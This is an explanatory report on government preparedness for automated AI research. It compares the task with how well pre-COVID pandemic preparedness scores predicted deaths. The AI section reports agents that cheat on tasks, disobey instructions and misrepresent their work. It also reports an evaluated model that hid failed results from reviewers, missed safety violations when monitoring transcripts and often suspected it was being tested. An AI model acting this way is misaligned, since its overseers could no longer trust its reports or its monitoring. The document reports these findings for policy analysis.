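# Preparedness for Automated AI Research: What It Requires and How to Measure It

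## Automated AI research and what being prepared for it means

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now use their own systems for a large and growing part of this work, and they can immediately use each improved system to help build the next. If this loop made AI progress much faster, governments and companies would have less time to notice new dangers, decide what to do and act. Preparedness concerns how likely they are to do this in time. Before COVID-19, public health experts similarly scored countries on their preparedness for a pandemic. Early studies found that countries with high scores did no better in the pandemic than those with low scores, or did worse, but later studies partly reversed that finding.

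In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people could. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026) quotes the passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but regards the explosion as speculative and as one of the promises that sustain the AI boom.

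### How developers build a model, and what agents now do

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from huge collections of text, typically by predicting the next word or piece of a word, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the program strengthens whatever led to good results. This second stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

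Besides training itself, building a model involves collecting and cleaning data, writing the training code, keeping the computers running, testing changes on small models before trying them on a large one, and testing the finished model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering, which covers the code, the infrastructure and the oversight of training, and research, where the hard part is deciding what to try.

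AI agents are models that act through a computer, for instance by running programs and correcting their own mistakes over many steps. According to the *Technical primer* published on 30 November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, agents inside AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same division of labour and adds that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

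So agents now do much of the engineering, and much of the research work of carrying out somebody's idea. People still choose the direction, though perhaps not only because they are better at it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite work in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. They also report that agents sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that an experienced researcher can solve in hours or days.

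### Partial automation, full automation and an intelligence explosion

Public discussion often conflates partial automation, full automation and an intelligence explosion. Partial automation is the present condition, in which AI agents do some of the work and people do or direct the rest. Full automation would mean that AI systems could develop a successor without any human work. The AI Security Institute's primer reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, while many other writers use it for any AI that helps to build better AI. An intelligence explosion concerns speed, and Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

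The share of research work that agents do is different from how much they speed research up. Suppose that agents did half of all research work instantly and that people took as long as before to do the other half. Research would then take half the time, so it would be twice as fast. If agents did 90% of the work, it would be ten times as fast, and human labour would stop limiting the speed only as the share approached 100%. Real research is more complicated, but this calculation shows why automating the last few tasks could matter more than automating the many before them.

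Even full automation might not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues list four kinds of friction: each further discovery may take more effort than the last, experiments need computing power and training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes take time (a large training run can last three months or more). An explosion could also begin before automation is complete, if the gains from partial automation grew large enough to sustain themselves. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not reached that threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Their author list includes senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so this is partly the industry's own assessment. Experts also disagree about how far automation will go, which is a separate question from how fast progress could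 become. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the points that still divided specialists at a workshop in July 2025.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. It also reports measures of how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company allocates its computing power. The 26% is different from the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI systems wrote, which Chan and colleagues put at over 80% by May 2026. If an engineer tells an agent exactly what to write and checks every line, the work counts toward the code figure but not the 26%.

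OpenAI has published several numbers, and they measure different things:

- In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
- In the same month, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported, it put the output of its agents at three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers.
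- In November it reported that agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

The first and last of these are in tension. A system that can do some tasks lasting days but fails more than half of the delegated tasks lasting an afternoon is powerful but unreliable, and someone has to find out which attempts failed. The 46% also covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Since OpenAI describes its planned automated researcher as working under human supervision, the company could fully meet its 2028 goal without reaching full automation in the strict sense.

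Companies reported all of these figures about themselves. The one outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which Anthropic commissioned to study its research from the inside. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. If agents had only taken over 26% of the work and done it instantly, the calculation above would give a speed-up of just 1.35 times or so. If METR is right, a good part of the gain must therefore come from agents' help with work that people still lead, or from causes other than AI. Outsiders cannot retrace the estimate, because METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence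 the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public that same month, which is a reason for caution about the size of the effect but hardly a reason to doubt that it exists.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who had their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) published the next day. They write that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that as a result recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, with no people taking part, "has come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace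 human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The directors believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

They are blunter about safety methods, writing that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. According to further passages quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and development could increasingly pass to AI systems, and accelerate, while people become less able to monitor those systems.

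Faisal also illustrates the worry with results from the institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. The extra information made its reviews less reliable, which matters if developers plan to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. In 85% of runs the model suspected it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

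In the letter, the directors express much more doubt about the forecast than about the state of the safety methods. A government can act on what they say about the methods without first settling whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

### Prepared for what?

According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham will respond by chairing a new AI Cabinet Committee, seeking an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and having the government review every department's cyber defences. The Budget has already added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

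The question has no answer as it stands. Preparedness is how likely an institution is to carry out a stated function, to a stated standard and in time, if a stated event occurs. As a formula:

preparedness = P(the institution performs the function, to the standard, within the time | the event occurs)

The expression has five blanks. The table fills them in three ways; the standards and deadlines are illustrations, and no government has adopted them.

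| Who | If this happens | Function | Standard | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | A developer's AI systems begin to do most of the work on their successor | Find out | Well enough to tell ministers what the systems can do | Two weeks |
| Department for Work and Pensions | An AI-enabled attack takes its services offline | Keep paying benefits | No claimant misses a payment | Three days |
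| AI Cabinet Committee | A developer loses control of a system that it uses internally | Have the system stopped | Outside experts confirm that no copy is running | One day |

The prospects for the first row look poor unless the developer cooperates. Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent, but they can refuse. Companies use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws and codes either do not adequately cover this use or do not specify what developers must report.

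An attack in late November 2026 came close to testing the second row. It forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and the government thinks AI tools probably enabled it. The outage is evidence of weakness, although a service can go offline without anyone missing a payment. A bill now before Parliament will require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers have promised only to review whether its rules should also cover government services.

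The third row depends on who has the legal power to give the order, and a new committee does not get that power just by being created.

Britain could pass one of these tests and fail the other two, so "Britain is prepared" is neither true nor false until someone fills in the blanks. Even then, the result is a probability, and turning it into a yes or no requires a cut-off.

Because the probability is conditional on the event, it does not depend on how likely the event is. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is improbable can still conclude that the government would handle one badly. The description of the event also needs to include its speed, because an institution that would cope with two years of steadily rising automation might be useless if the same change took two months.

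### Adoption, resilience, plans and frameworks

Several other concepts have similar names, including a country's readiness to adopt AI in its economy, which depends on good networks, skilled workers and firms eager to buy AI tools. This readiness can help in an emergency, and Chan and colleagues recommend that governments learn to use AI safely in their own policy work so that they can respond faster. But a country could lead the world in adoption without knowing what is happening inside the companies that supply its AI. Heavy adoption also gives it more to lose when those systems fail.

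Resilience is the ability to keep going after any kind of shock, or to recover from it. A benefits office that can pay people without its computers is resilient to hackers, floods and power cuts, even if its managers know nothing about AI. Resilience is valuable because nobody has to foresee the shock, but it doesn't help anyone detect or stop one.

A plan counts as preparedness to the extent that named people have the authority, staff, information and practice to carry it out before the deadline. Most of what Burnham announced in November consists of commitments, reviews and plans to come. Giving these full marks now would measure intentions, though they may turn into capacities later.

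A company's "preparedness framework" is different from preparedness in this sense. OpenAI uses the term for the document in which it classifies its models by how dangerous their capabilities are and sets the safeguards each level requires. A classification can serve as a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that obliges a named body to take a named action. But it describes the model, and a company can classify a model correctly and still be slow to shut it down.

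### The functions that matter

Chan and colleagues urge policymakers to gain visibility into automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare to adapt to its effects. Establishing who has the authority to act should be treated as a separate, fourth function, between the first and second, because a government can have good information and strong tools but nobody entitled to use them.

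Being prepared partly means knowing how much of the research AI systems do, how fast they are improving, and whether people still oversee them. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports to governments and outside auditors, and perhaps auditors who work inside the companies.

Deciding means a body with the authority to act reaches a decision in time to make a difference. Progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so Chan and colleagues want measures prepared in advance and activated as evidence comes in.

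Slowing or containing covers the ways to carry out such a decision. Examples include limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, a way to pause particular research jobs in a data centre, and isolated networks that an AI system cannot copy itself out of.

Absorbing the effects means protecting people from whatever the first three functions fail to prevent, including attacks, lost jobs and conflict between states. This function is the hardest to speed up, because much of the work is physical. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject each person.

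## Pandemic preparedness scores and what happened in COVID-19

A pandemic requires a government to perform the same four functions. By the end of 2019, public health experts had scored almost every country on how well it could perform them. COVID-19 arrived within months, so researchers could check the scores' predictive validity, which is how well scores given beforehand forecast performance in a real event.

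### How experts scored countries

Most of the studies use the Global Health Security Index, which combines many indicators into a single number. Each indicator is something observable that the index's makers treat as a sign of preparedness. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the index in October 2019. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, collected the data.

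The *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) scores 195 countries from 0 to 100, based on analysts' answers to 140 questions about each country. The questions belong to 34 indicators, grouped into six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers political, social and economic conditions that make a country vulnerable. The overall score is a weighted average of the six category scores.

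The analysts used only public sources, on the principle that everyone is safer when countries can see one another's gaps. Countries therefore received no credit for capacities that were not publicly documented. Some questions asked whether a country regularly tested a capacity in exercises or had used it in a real emergency. The Economist Intelligence Unit also invited all 195 countries to check the data, and 16 responded. The average score was 40.2, and even the 60 high-income countries averaged only 51.9. The United States ranked first, but Cameron and colleagues concluded that no country was fully prepared.

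The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its own procedure, the Joint External Evaluation, after the slow international response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Governments volunteer for the evaluation, and outside experts then assess the country's capacities together with national officials. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* (Maruta and Moyo, 2022) reports that 42 African countries averaged 40% across the evaluation's 19 core capacities and 32% on the Index. Separately, the International Health Regulations require governments to assess themselves every year and send the results to the WHO.

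### The early studies

In the first months of the pandemic, researchers began comparing preparedness scores with deaths. Many used the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. If the scores worked, *r* should have been negative, meaning that higher scores went with fewer deaths.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared both scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 11 March and 1 July 2020. The correlation with deaths was weak and positive, at 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, so higher-scoring countries tended to report more deaths, not fewer. High-scoring countries also didn't find their first case sooner. The two scores correlated with each other at 0.82, so if one was a poor predictor, the other was likely to be one too.

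Other teams reached similar conclusions:

- Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, trace the puzzle partly to a paper of May 2020 by Aitken and colleagues, whose title calls the Index "predictive of COVID-19 burden, but in the opposite direction".
- In October 2020, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared 36 mostly rich countries, the members of the OECD, and found that their scores did not match their performance.
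- In April 2021 a WHO assessment of the 100 countries that had completed a Joint External Evaluation found no correlation with COVID-19 outcomes, as Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) recount in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*.

Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* that, according to most published attempts to check it, the Index had failed its first real test, COVID-19.

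But the results of those attempts depended heavily on their timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom as the pandemic went on. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between Index scores and COVID-19 deaths per person was 0.52. It had vanished by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021, although the scores had not changed. A likely explanation is that the virus first reached the countries with the most international travel, which tend to be rich and to score well, so early death tolls partly reflected which countries were hit first. The sample was small, and all the countries in it keep fairly good records. Comparisons across the whole world had a further problem that waiting could not fix.

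### How the better performer can report more deaths

Suppose country A is rich, has an old population and scores 66 on the Index, while country B is poor, has a young population and scores 33. The true death rate from COVID-19 is 100 per 100,000 people in A and 200 in B.

Most people who die of COVID-19 in A have had a test, and a doctor records the cause of death, so 75% of the deaths enter the official count. In B, 9% do. A therefore reports 75 deaths per 100,000 and B reports 18. Anyone who compares the official figures will conclude that the better-prepared country did about four times worse, although its true death rate was half as high. In general:

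reported deaths in A ÷ reported deaths in B = (true deaths in A ÷ true deaths in B) × (share counted in A ÷ share counted in B)

Here that is 0.5 × 8.3, or about 4.2.

The invented figures are close to real estimates. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that high-income countries as a group counted 74.6% of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa 8.81%. The two groups averaged 65.8 and 32.9 on the 2021 edition of the Index. Higher scores predicted more complete counts of deaths, even after an adjustment for income.

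Age distorts the comparison as well, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people and rich countries have more of them. Suppose that people of every age had died at the rates seen in the United States. Given their populations, A would then have lost 200 people per 100,000, and B only 50. Measured against that benchmark, A did much better than B:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
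| Index score | 66 | 33 |
| True deaths per 100,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Share of deaths counted | 75% | 9% |
| Reported deaths per 100,000 | 75 | 18 |
| Deaths per 100,000 expected at American rates for each age | 200 | 50 |
| True deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.5 | 4.0 |

### The reanalysis

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made both corrections for 183 countries. Instead of reported COVID-19 deaths they used excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier trends would lead one to expect, whatever the recorded cause. They took estimates for 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. They then adjusted for age, as in the last two rows of the table:

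comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (American COVID-19 death rate at each age × number of people of that age in the country)

A country with a ratio of 2 lost twice as many people as it would have at American rates. Ratios ranged from −0.33, in a country with fewer deaths than normal, to 14.3. The population-weighted world average was 1.79.

Excess mortality had the expected relation to the Index only after the age adjustment. The correlation was 0.11 before the adjustment, which is close to zero, and −0.39 after it. When Ledesma and colleagues also held income per person constant, each extra 5 points on the Index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37 lower). For two equally rich countries 20 points apart, the difference is 0.84, which is large compared with the world average of 1.79. The result was nearly the same with the 2019 edition of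 the Index, so it does not depend on scores that analysts revised during the pandemic.

A correlation of −0.39 still leaves about 85% of the variation between countries unaccounted for (0.39 squared is 0.15). The six categories also differed widely:

| | Correlation with the mortality ratio | Change in the ratio for 5 more points, at equal income |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Index | −0.39 | −0.21 |
| Prevention | −0.32 | −0.11 |
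| Detection and reporting | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Rapid response | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| Health system | −0.29 | −0.10 (could be zero) |
| International norms | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Risk environment | −0.59 | −0.30 |

The risk environment, the category least concerned with disease, best predicted deaths. One item in it, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60 with deaths, stronger than that of the whole Index. Items closer to emergency work predicted deaths poorly. The correlation was −0.12 for exercising response plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. These results raise a question about construct validity, which is how well a score measures what it is named after. Much of the Index's predictive power may have come from its measure of competent government, a measure that would predict outcomes in floods or bank failures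 just as well.

A more serious weakness is that the result depends on which estimates of excess mortality are used. When Ledesma and colleagues used the WHO's estimates instead, the effect of 5 more points changed from −0.21 to +0.07, and with *The Economist*'s estimates it was +0.01. Neither of the new effects differed clearly from zero. Only the risk environment remained associated with lower mortality.

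The estimates differ most for countries with low scores. For countries that scored below 40, IHME's estimates of excess mortality were generally two to three times the WHO's. Almost all of sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia lacked complete death records, so all three groups filled the gaps with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* relied too heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths and so carried over the undercounting in those reports. They have some independent evidence for this, including a study in Zambia that tested the dead and found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. But IHME's models had to predict deaths from other features of a country. If those features overlap with what the Index measures, such as the quality of health care, then the models themselves produced part of the relation between the scores and estimated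 mortality.

The team also had a stake in the result. Its senior author, Jennifer Nuzzo, had co-led the Index, and three of the other authors worked at NTI. They deserve credit for publishing the unfavourable check themselves, but the case for the Index needs support from independent researchers.

### The American exception

The United States, which ranked first for preparedness, did not do well even after these corrections. NTI's *New Study Shows Robust Pandemic Preparedness Strongly Linked to Lower COVID-19 Mortality* reports that 62 countries had lower mortality ratios than the United States, which came 41st among the 57 high-income countries in the study.

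Ledesma and colleagues blame how the United States used its capacities. States adopted different control measures, official rules delayed the early distribution of testing equipment, and mixed messages may have made people less willing to comply. They add that the United States ranked only 30th among those 57 countries for its risk environment, while Iceland, Australia and New Zealand ranked in the top 20 and had some of the lowest ratios. This explanation is plausible, but they developed it after the results were known, and a country ranked in the middle for risk environment would still have been expected to finish higher than 41st.

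In *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, Kavanagh, Stiglitz and colleagues treat the American case as typical. They write that studies have found no association between preparedness measures and outcomes, and that American COVID-19 death rates were more than twice the global average. They do not account for the reanalysis, and if their global average comes from reported deaths, it is too low for the reasons above. One exception, such as the United States, cannot refute a correlation that leaves most of the variation unexplained. But the exception matters to a government assessing its own readiness, because a correlation that holds on average across 183 countries may be very little help in judging one of them.

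The Index's developers reply that they never meant it to forecast outcomes. *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security* (Rose, Paterra and colleagues, 2021) compares it to an inspection of a city's fire safety. An inspector can find out whether the alarms work and whether people have practised leaving the building, but not whether they will leave when the alarm rings. The comparison is fair, but governments use the Index to decide where to spend money, and they have little reason to spend more on the items it lists unless countries that have them tend to suffer less.

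### Which parts mattered over the first 500 days

Rose and colleagues, several of whom also worked for the organisations behind the Index, examined its components instead of the overall score. They used figures from *The Economist* for excess deaths per 100,000 people at 100, 300, 400 and 500 days after each country's first confirmed case. Counting from the first case let them compare countries at the same stage, even though the virus reached some later than others. Between 112 and 128 countries had enough data, depending on the number of days.

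The factors most strongly associated with fewer deaths were not part of the Index. Each extra point on a 0-to-100 scale of perceived freedom from corruption was associated with 1.9 fewer deaths per 100,000 at 100 days and 3.7 fewer at 500 days. Island countries had 51 fewer deaths per 100,000 than other countries at 100 days and about 121 fewer at 500 days. Greater social cohesion was also associated with fewer deaths throughout.

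Countries that had dealt with SARS or MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, did better against COVID-19 for the first 300 days, but the difference then faded. The size and quality of the epidemiological workforce made little difference at first and may have helped later, though the evidence for that later benefit is weak. Some countries built new capacities during the pandemic, which a score fixed in 2019 could not reflect.

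Rose and colleagues found that countries that scored higher for exercising their response plans had more deaths at 100 days, by 0.32 per 100,000 for each point. This is not enough to conclude that exercises do harm, because the study arrived at its 12 components by repeatedly discarding the weakest from a longer list and testing the rest on the same data, which can make chance patterns look solid. By 400 days the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, and Ledesma and colleagues found a weak relation in the opposite direction. The two studies also disagree about political and security risk. Countries with safer conditions had more deaths in Rose and colleagues' model and fewer in the reanalysis. Studies that use different death estimates and adjustments can find opposite signs for the same component, so one of these lists alone is not a sound basis for choosing which capacities to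 fund.

### Islands could close their borders

Islands had a large advantage, which suggested that they might be confounding the comparison. Boyd and colleagues, New Zealand researchers who had no part in making the Index, tested this in a study published in December 2025. The study covered 194 countries and other jurisdictions, and analysed 47 islands separately from 142 non-islands. It compared 2019 scores with age-adjusted excess mortality for 2020 and 2021, controlling for income and government corruption.

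Among non-island countries, those with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000, the model predicted 26.7 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. The predicted drop is larger for countries with more deaths because the model uses the cube root of mortality. Among island countries, scores had no detectable association with mortality. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere.

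Boyd and colleagues attribute this to border control. An island that keeps the virus out has less need for the laboratories, hospital beds and contact tracers that earn points on the Index. The explanation fits New Zealand better than the United Kingdom, which they also count as an island. But if it is right, one effective measure, available to some countries because of their geography, could make up for weakness in nearly every other capacity.

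This is the best support for the Index from outside the group that made it. But it is less independent than it looks, because the mortality estimates came from the Global Burden of Disease Study, which IHME coordinates. If IHME has overestimated deaths in countries with low scores, Boyd and colleagues will have repeated the error.

### Preparedness or wealth?

Rich countries score higher than poor ones and can afford better hospitals, faster access to vaccines and generous support for people who stay at home, so a score might predict deaths only because it reflects wealth. Dieleman and colleagues made this objection in the title of a 2024 paper, writing that assessments of preparedness measures "must properly account for national income". Boyd and colleagues responded by using the logarithm of income, because income varies so widely between countries, and still found the relation between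 scores and deaths in non-island countries.

A study published in July 2026 in the *Journal of Global Health* avoids the dispute over modelled deaths. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, included only countries that had recorded deaths every month from 2015 to 2024, which left 59. For each country they projected the trend of 2015–2019 forward and calculated:

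excess mortality ratio = (observed deaths − expected deaths) ÷ expected deaths

Dividing by expected deaths partly allows for age as well, since an older population has more deaths in any normal year.

Across all 59 countries, those with higher scores had significantly lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the relation was weak from 2022 onward. When Jang and colleagues separated the advanced economies (average score 57.9) from the emerging ones (47.4), the relation shrank within each group, and in most years they could not detect it. They conclude that the Index indicates a country's general capacity better than it predicts deaths among countries at a similar stage of development.

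Another 2026 study, *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, is consistent with this, since richer countries in its sample had lower excess mortality after adjustment for age. But the result from Jang and colleagues does not prove that preparedness made no difference. Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves each group with fewer countries and less variety in their scores, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate effect. The sample also leaves out most poor countries, where the differences in both scores and deaths are greatest. Wealth may also make a country safer by paying for the laboratories and trained staff that preparedness requires. On this evidence, the Index cannot show whether 5 more points would save lives in a country whose wealth stayed the same.

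Jang and colleagues put all six categories into one model for 2021 and found that higher scores in two of them, early detection and the risk environment, were associated with lower excess mortality. They warn that the categories overlap too much to treat their effects as fully separate.

### Trust in government and in other people

The most influential negative result came from Bollyky and colleagues, who published it in *The Lancet* in 2022. They studied 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021 and split the death rate into two parts:

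deaths per person = infections per person × deaths per infection

The number of infections depends largely on how well a society prevents the virus from spreading, and the number of deaths per infection depends largely on who catches it and what care they get. The team first adjusted both figures for conditions that governments could not quickly change, including altitude, season, population density and income for infections, and age, body weight and smoking for deaths per infection. They then tested 12 measures of preparedness, along with 7 of health care and 10 of other social and political conditions.

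Infections and deaths per infection had no meaningful relation to scores on the Index or the Joint External Evaluation, to the components of those scores, or to measures of health-care capacity. IHME's announcement of the study, *Lack of trust has helped fuel the COVID-19 pandemic, new study shows* (2022), contrasts the Philippines and the Dominican Republic, which ranked fairly low on preparedness but kept infections and deaths low, with France and the United States, which ranked higher and fared much worse.

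Trust had a much stronger relation with infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimated how many fewer infections the world would have had if every country had been at least as trusting as Denmark, which stood at the 75th percentile. Danish levels of trust in government would have reduced infections by 12.9% (uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%), and Danish levels of trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). Where vaccines were widely available, more trusting countries also vaccinated more of their people, which is one way trust could have reduced infections.

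Those figures hold only if trust caused the difference, which the study cannot show. Distrustful societies also tend to be unequal and corrupt, and the researchers tested each factor separately, so the 40.3% may include effects of inequality or corruption. Some countries had no survey data on trust. Ledesma and colleagues found that, among countries with equal income, those with more public confidence in government had lower mortality, but they found no such relation for trust in health advice. The conditions that Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for left 60.6% of the variation in infections unexplained. Trust belongs in any explanation of why countries fared differently, but the claim that raising it would have prevented about 40% of infections is much less secure.

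Like Ledesma and colleagues, Bollyky and colleagues used IHME's estimates, so the data source cannot be the main reason they disagree about preparedness. Part of the reason may be that Bollyky and colleagues looked at infections and deaths per infection separately. A score slightly related to each could be more clearly related to total deaths, which combine the two. The two studies also handled income differently. Bollyky and colleagues first removed from the outcomes everything that varied with income, then tested the scores. Since richer countries tend to have higher scores, this attributes to income any effect the two share. Ledesma and colleagues put income and the score into the same calculation, which gives the score a better chance of showing an effect.

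### What survives of "the scores failed to predict"

Countries with higher preparedness scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, even in the sample with complete death records. But the scores did not reliably predict which of two similarly wealthy countries would lose fewer people, and they were a poor guide to how any single country would perform. The mistaken claim that better-prepared countries did worse came from comparing official death counts, often early ones, between countries that differed greatly in the age of their populations and in how many of their deaths they recorded.

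## What the COVID-19 result does and does not show about AI

The Index's weak record in COVID-19 may be a reason to doubt scores of governments' preparedness for automated AI research, depending on why the record was weak. The tests of the Index may have been faulty, the Index may have left out something important, or it may have been designed for a different purpose. Each explanation would have a different implication for AI.

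### Predictive validity and construct validity

Researchers can test a score's predictive validity, or how well it forecasts outcomes, by comparing scores with those outcomes. Construct validity, or whether a score measures what it is named after, takes more argument, because researchers have to define the concept, work out what it should lead them to observe, and rule out other explanations for those observations.

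A score can predict an outcome without measuring the underlying skill, or the reverse. Car insurers predict accidents fairly well from a driver's age and address, but neither measures driving skill. Their method is good enough for setting a price, but it doesn't show drivers how to improve. A driving examiner may measure skill accurately and still be bad at predicting who will crash next year, because crashes also depend on the weather, how far people drive and everyone else on the road.

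The Index resembles the insurer's method more than its name suggests. Jang and colleagues found that advanced economies scored 16 points higher than emerging ones on the risk environment, but only 7 to 12 points higher on each of the other five categories. The risk environment also had the largest influence on their model's predictions of excess mortality for 2021, which were 11.6% for advanced economies and 28.3% for emerging ones. A score can predict excess mortality well by distinguishing richer, better-governed countries from poorer ones.

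The same problem appears within the "rapid response" category. Ledesma and colleagues found that, of its seven indicators, access to communications infrastructure was the most closely related to low mortality (−0.40). That indicator largely reflects how many people have phones and internet connections. Emergency response operations had almost no relation to mortality. A health minister who wanted a better emergency service and took the category's name at face value could easily spend money on the wrong thing.

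### Three explanations of the weak record

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19 for the WHO, concluded that preparedness scores had failed to predict outcomes and needed a fundamental reassessment. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, who study how to measure preparedness, called that conclusion misleading in a 2023 paper and in a post about it, *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?*. They blame the early studies that tested the scores, which relied on death counts of very uneven quality, reduced each country's performance to a single number and compared countries at one date, a poor way to judge policies that governments kept changing. Markovic and colleagues likewise attribute the puzzling result largely to oversimplified analysis.

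Faulty tests explain why countries with high scores seemed to do worse, but not why, even with complete death records, the relation between scores and deaths faded among countries at a similar stage of development. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer also judge favorable results more leniently. They welcome the reanalysis by Ledesma and colleagues, which corrected the death counts and covered two years but still gave each country one cumulative number and compared countries once. If that design is too crude to discredit the Index, the reanalysis can't vindicate it either.

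Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer also argue that the scores measured health capacities but not the political leadership needed to use them or the trust needed for people to cooperate. They favor leaving these out of the scores because governments can hold one another to their obligations under the International Health Regulations, but not to having good leaders.

They cite the Index's risk environment category, which partly covers government and trust. They report that Ledesma and colleagues found it had the strongest relation to mortality after controlling for the other five categories. But Ledesma and colleagues tested each category separately, alongside income, so their figures cannot separate the effect of good government from that of the laboratories and disease surveillance that well-governed countries also tend to have. In the model by Jang and colleagues, which included all six categories,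 the risk environment and early detection were both still related to mortality, which gives the explanation some support. However, "leadership" is a vague term. If observers judge leaders by how many people died, they can attribute any bad result to poor leadership afterwards, but they cannot use leadership to predict one. A score fixed in 2019 could rate a country's institutions, but not the decisions of whoever held office when the virus arrived.

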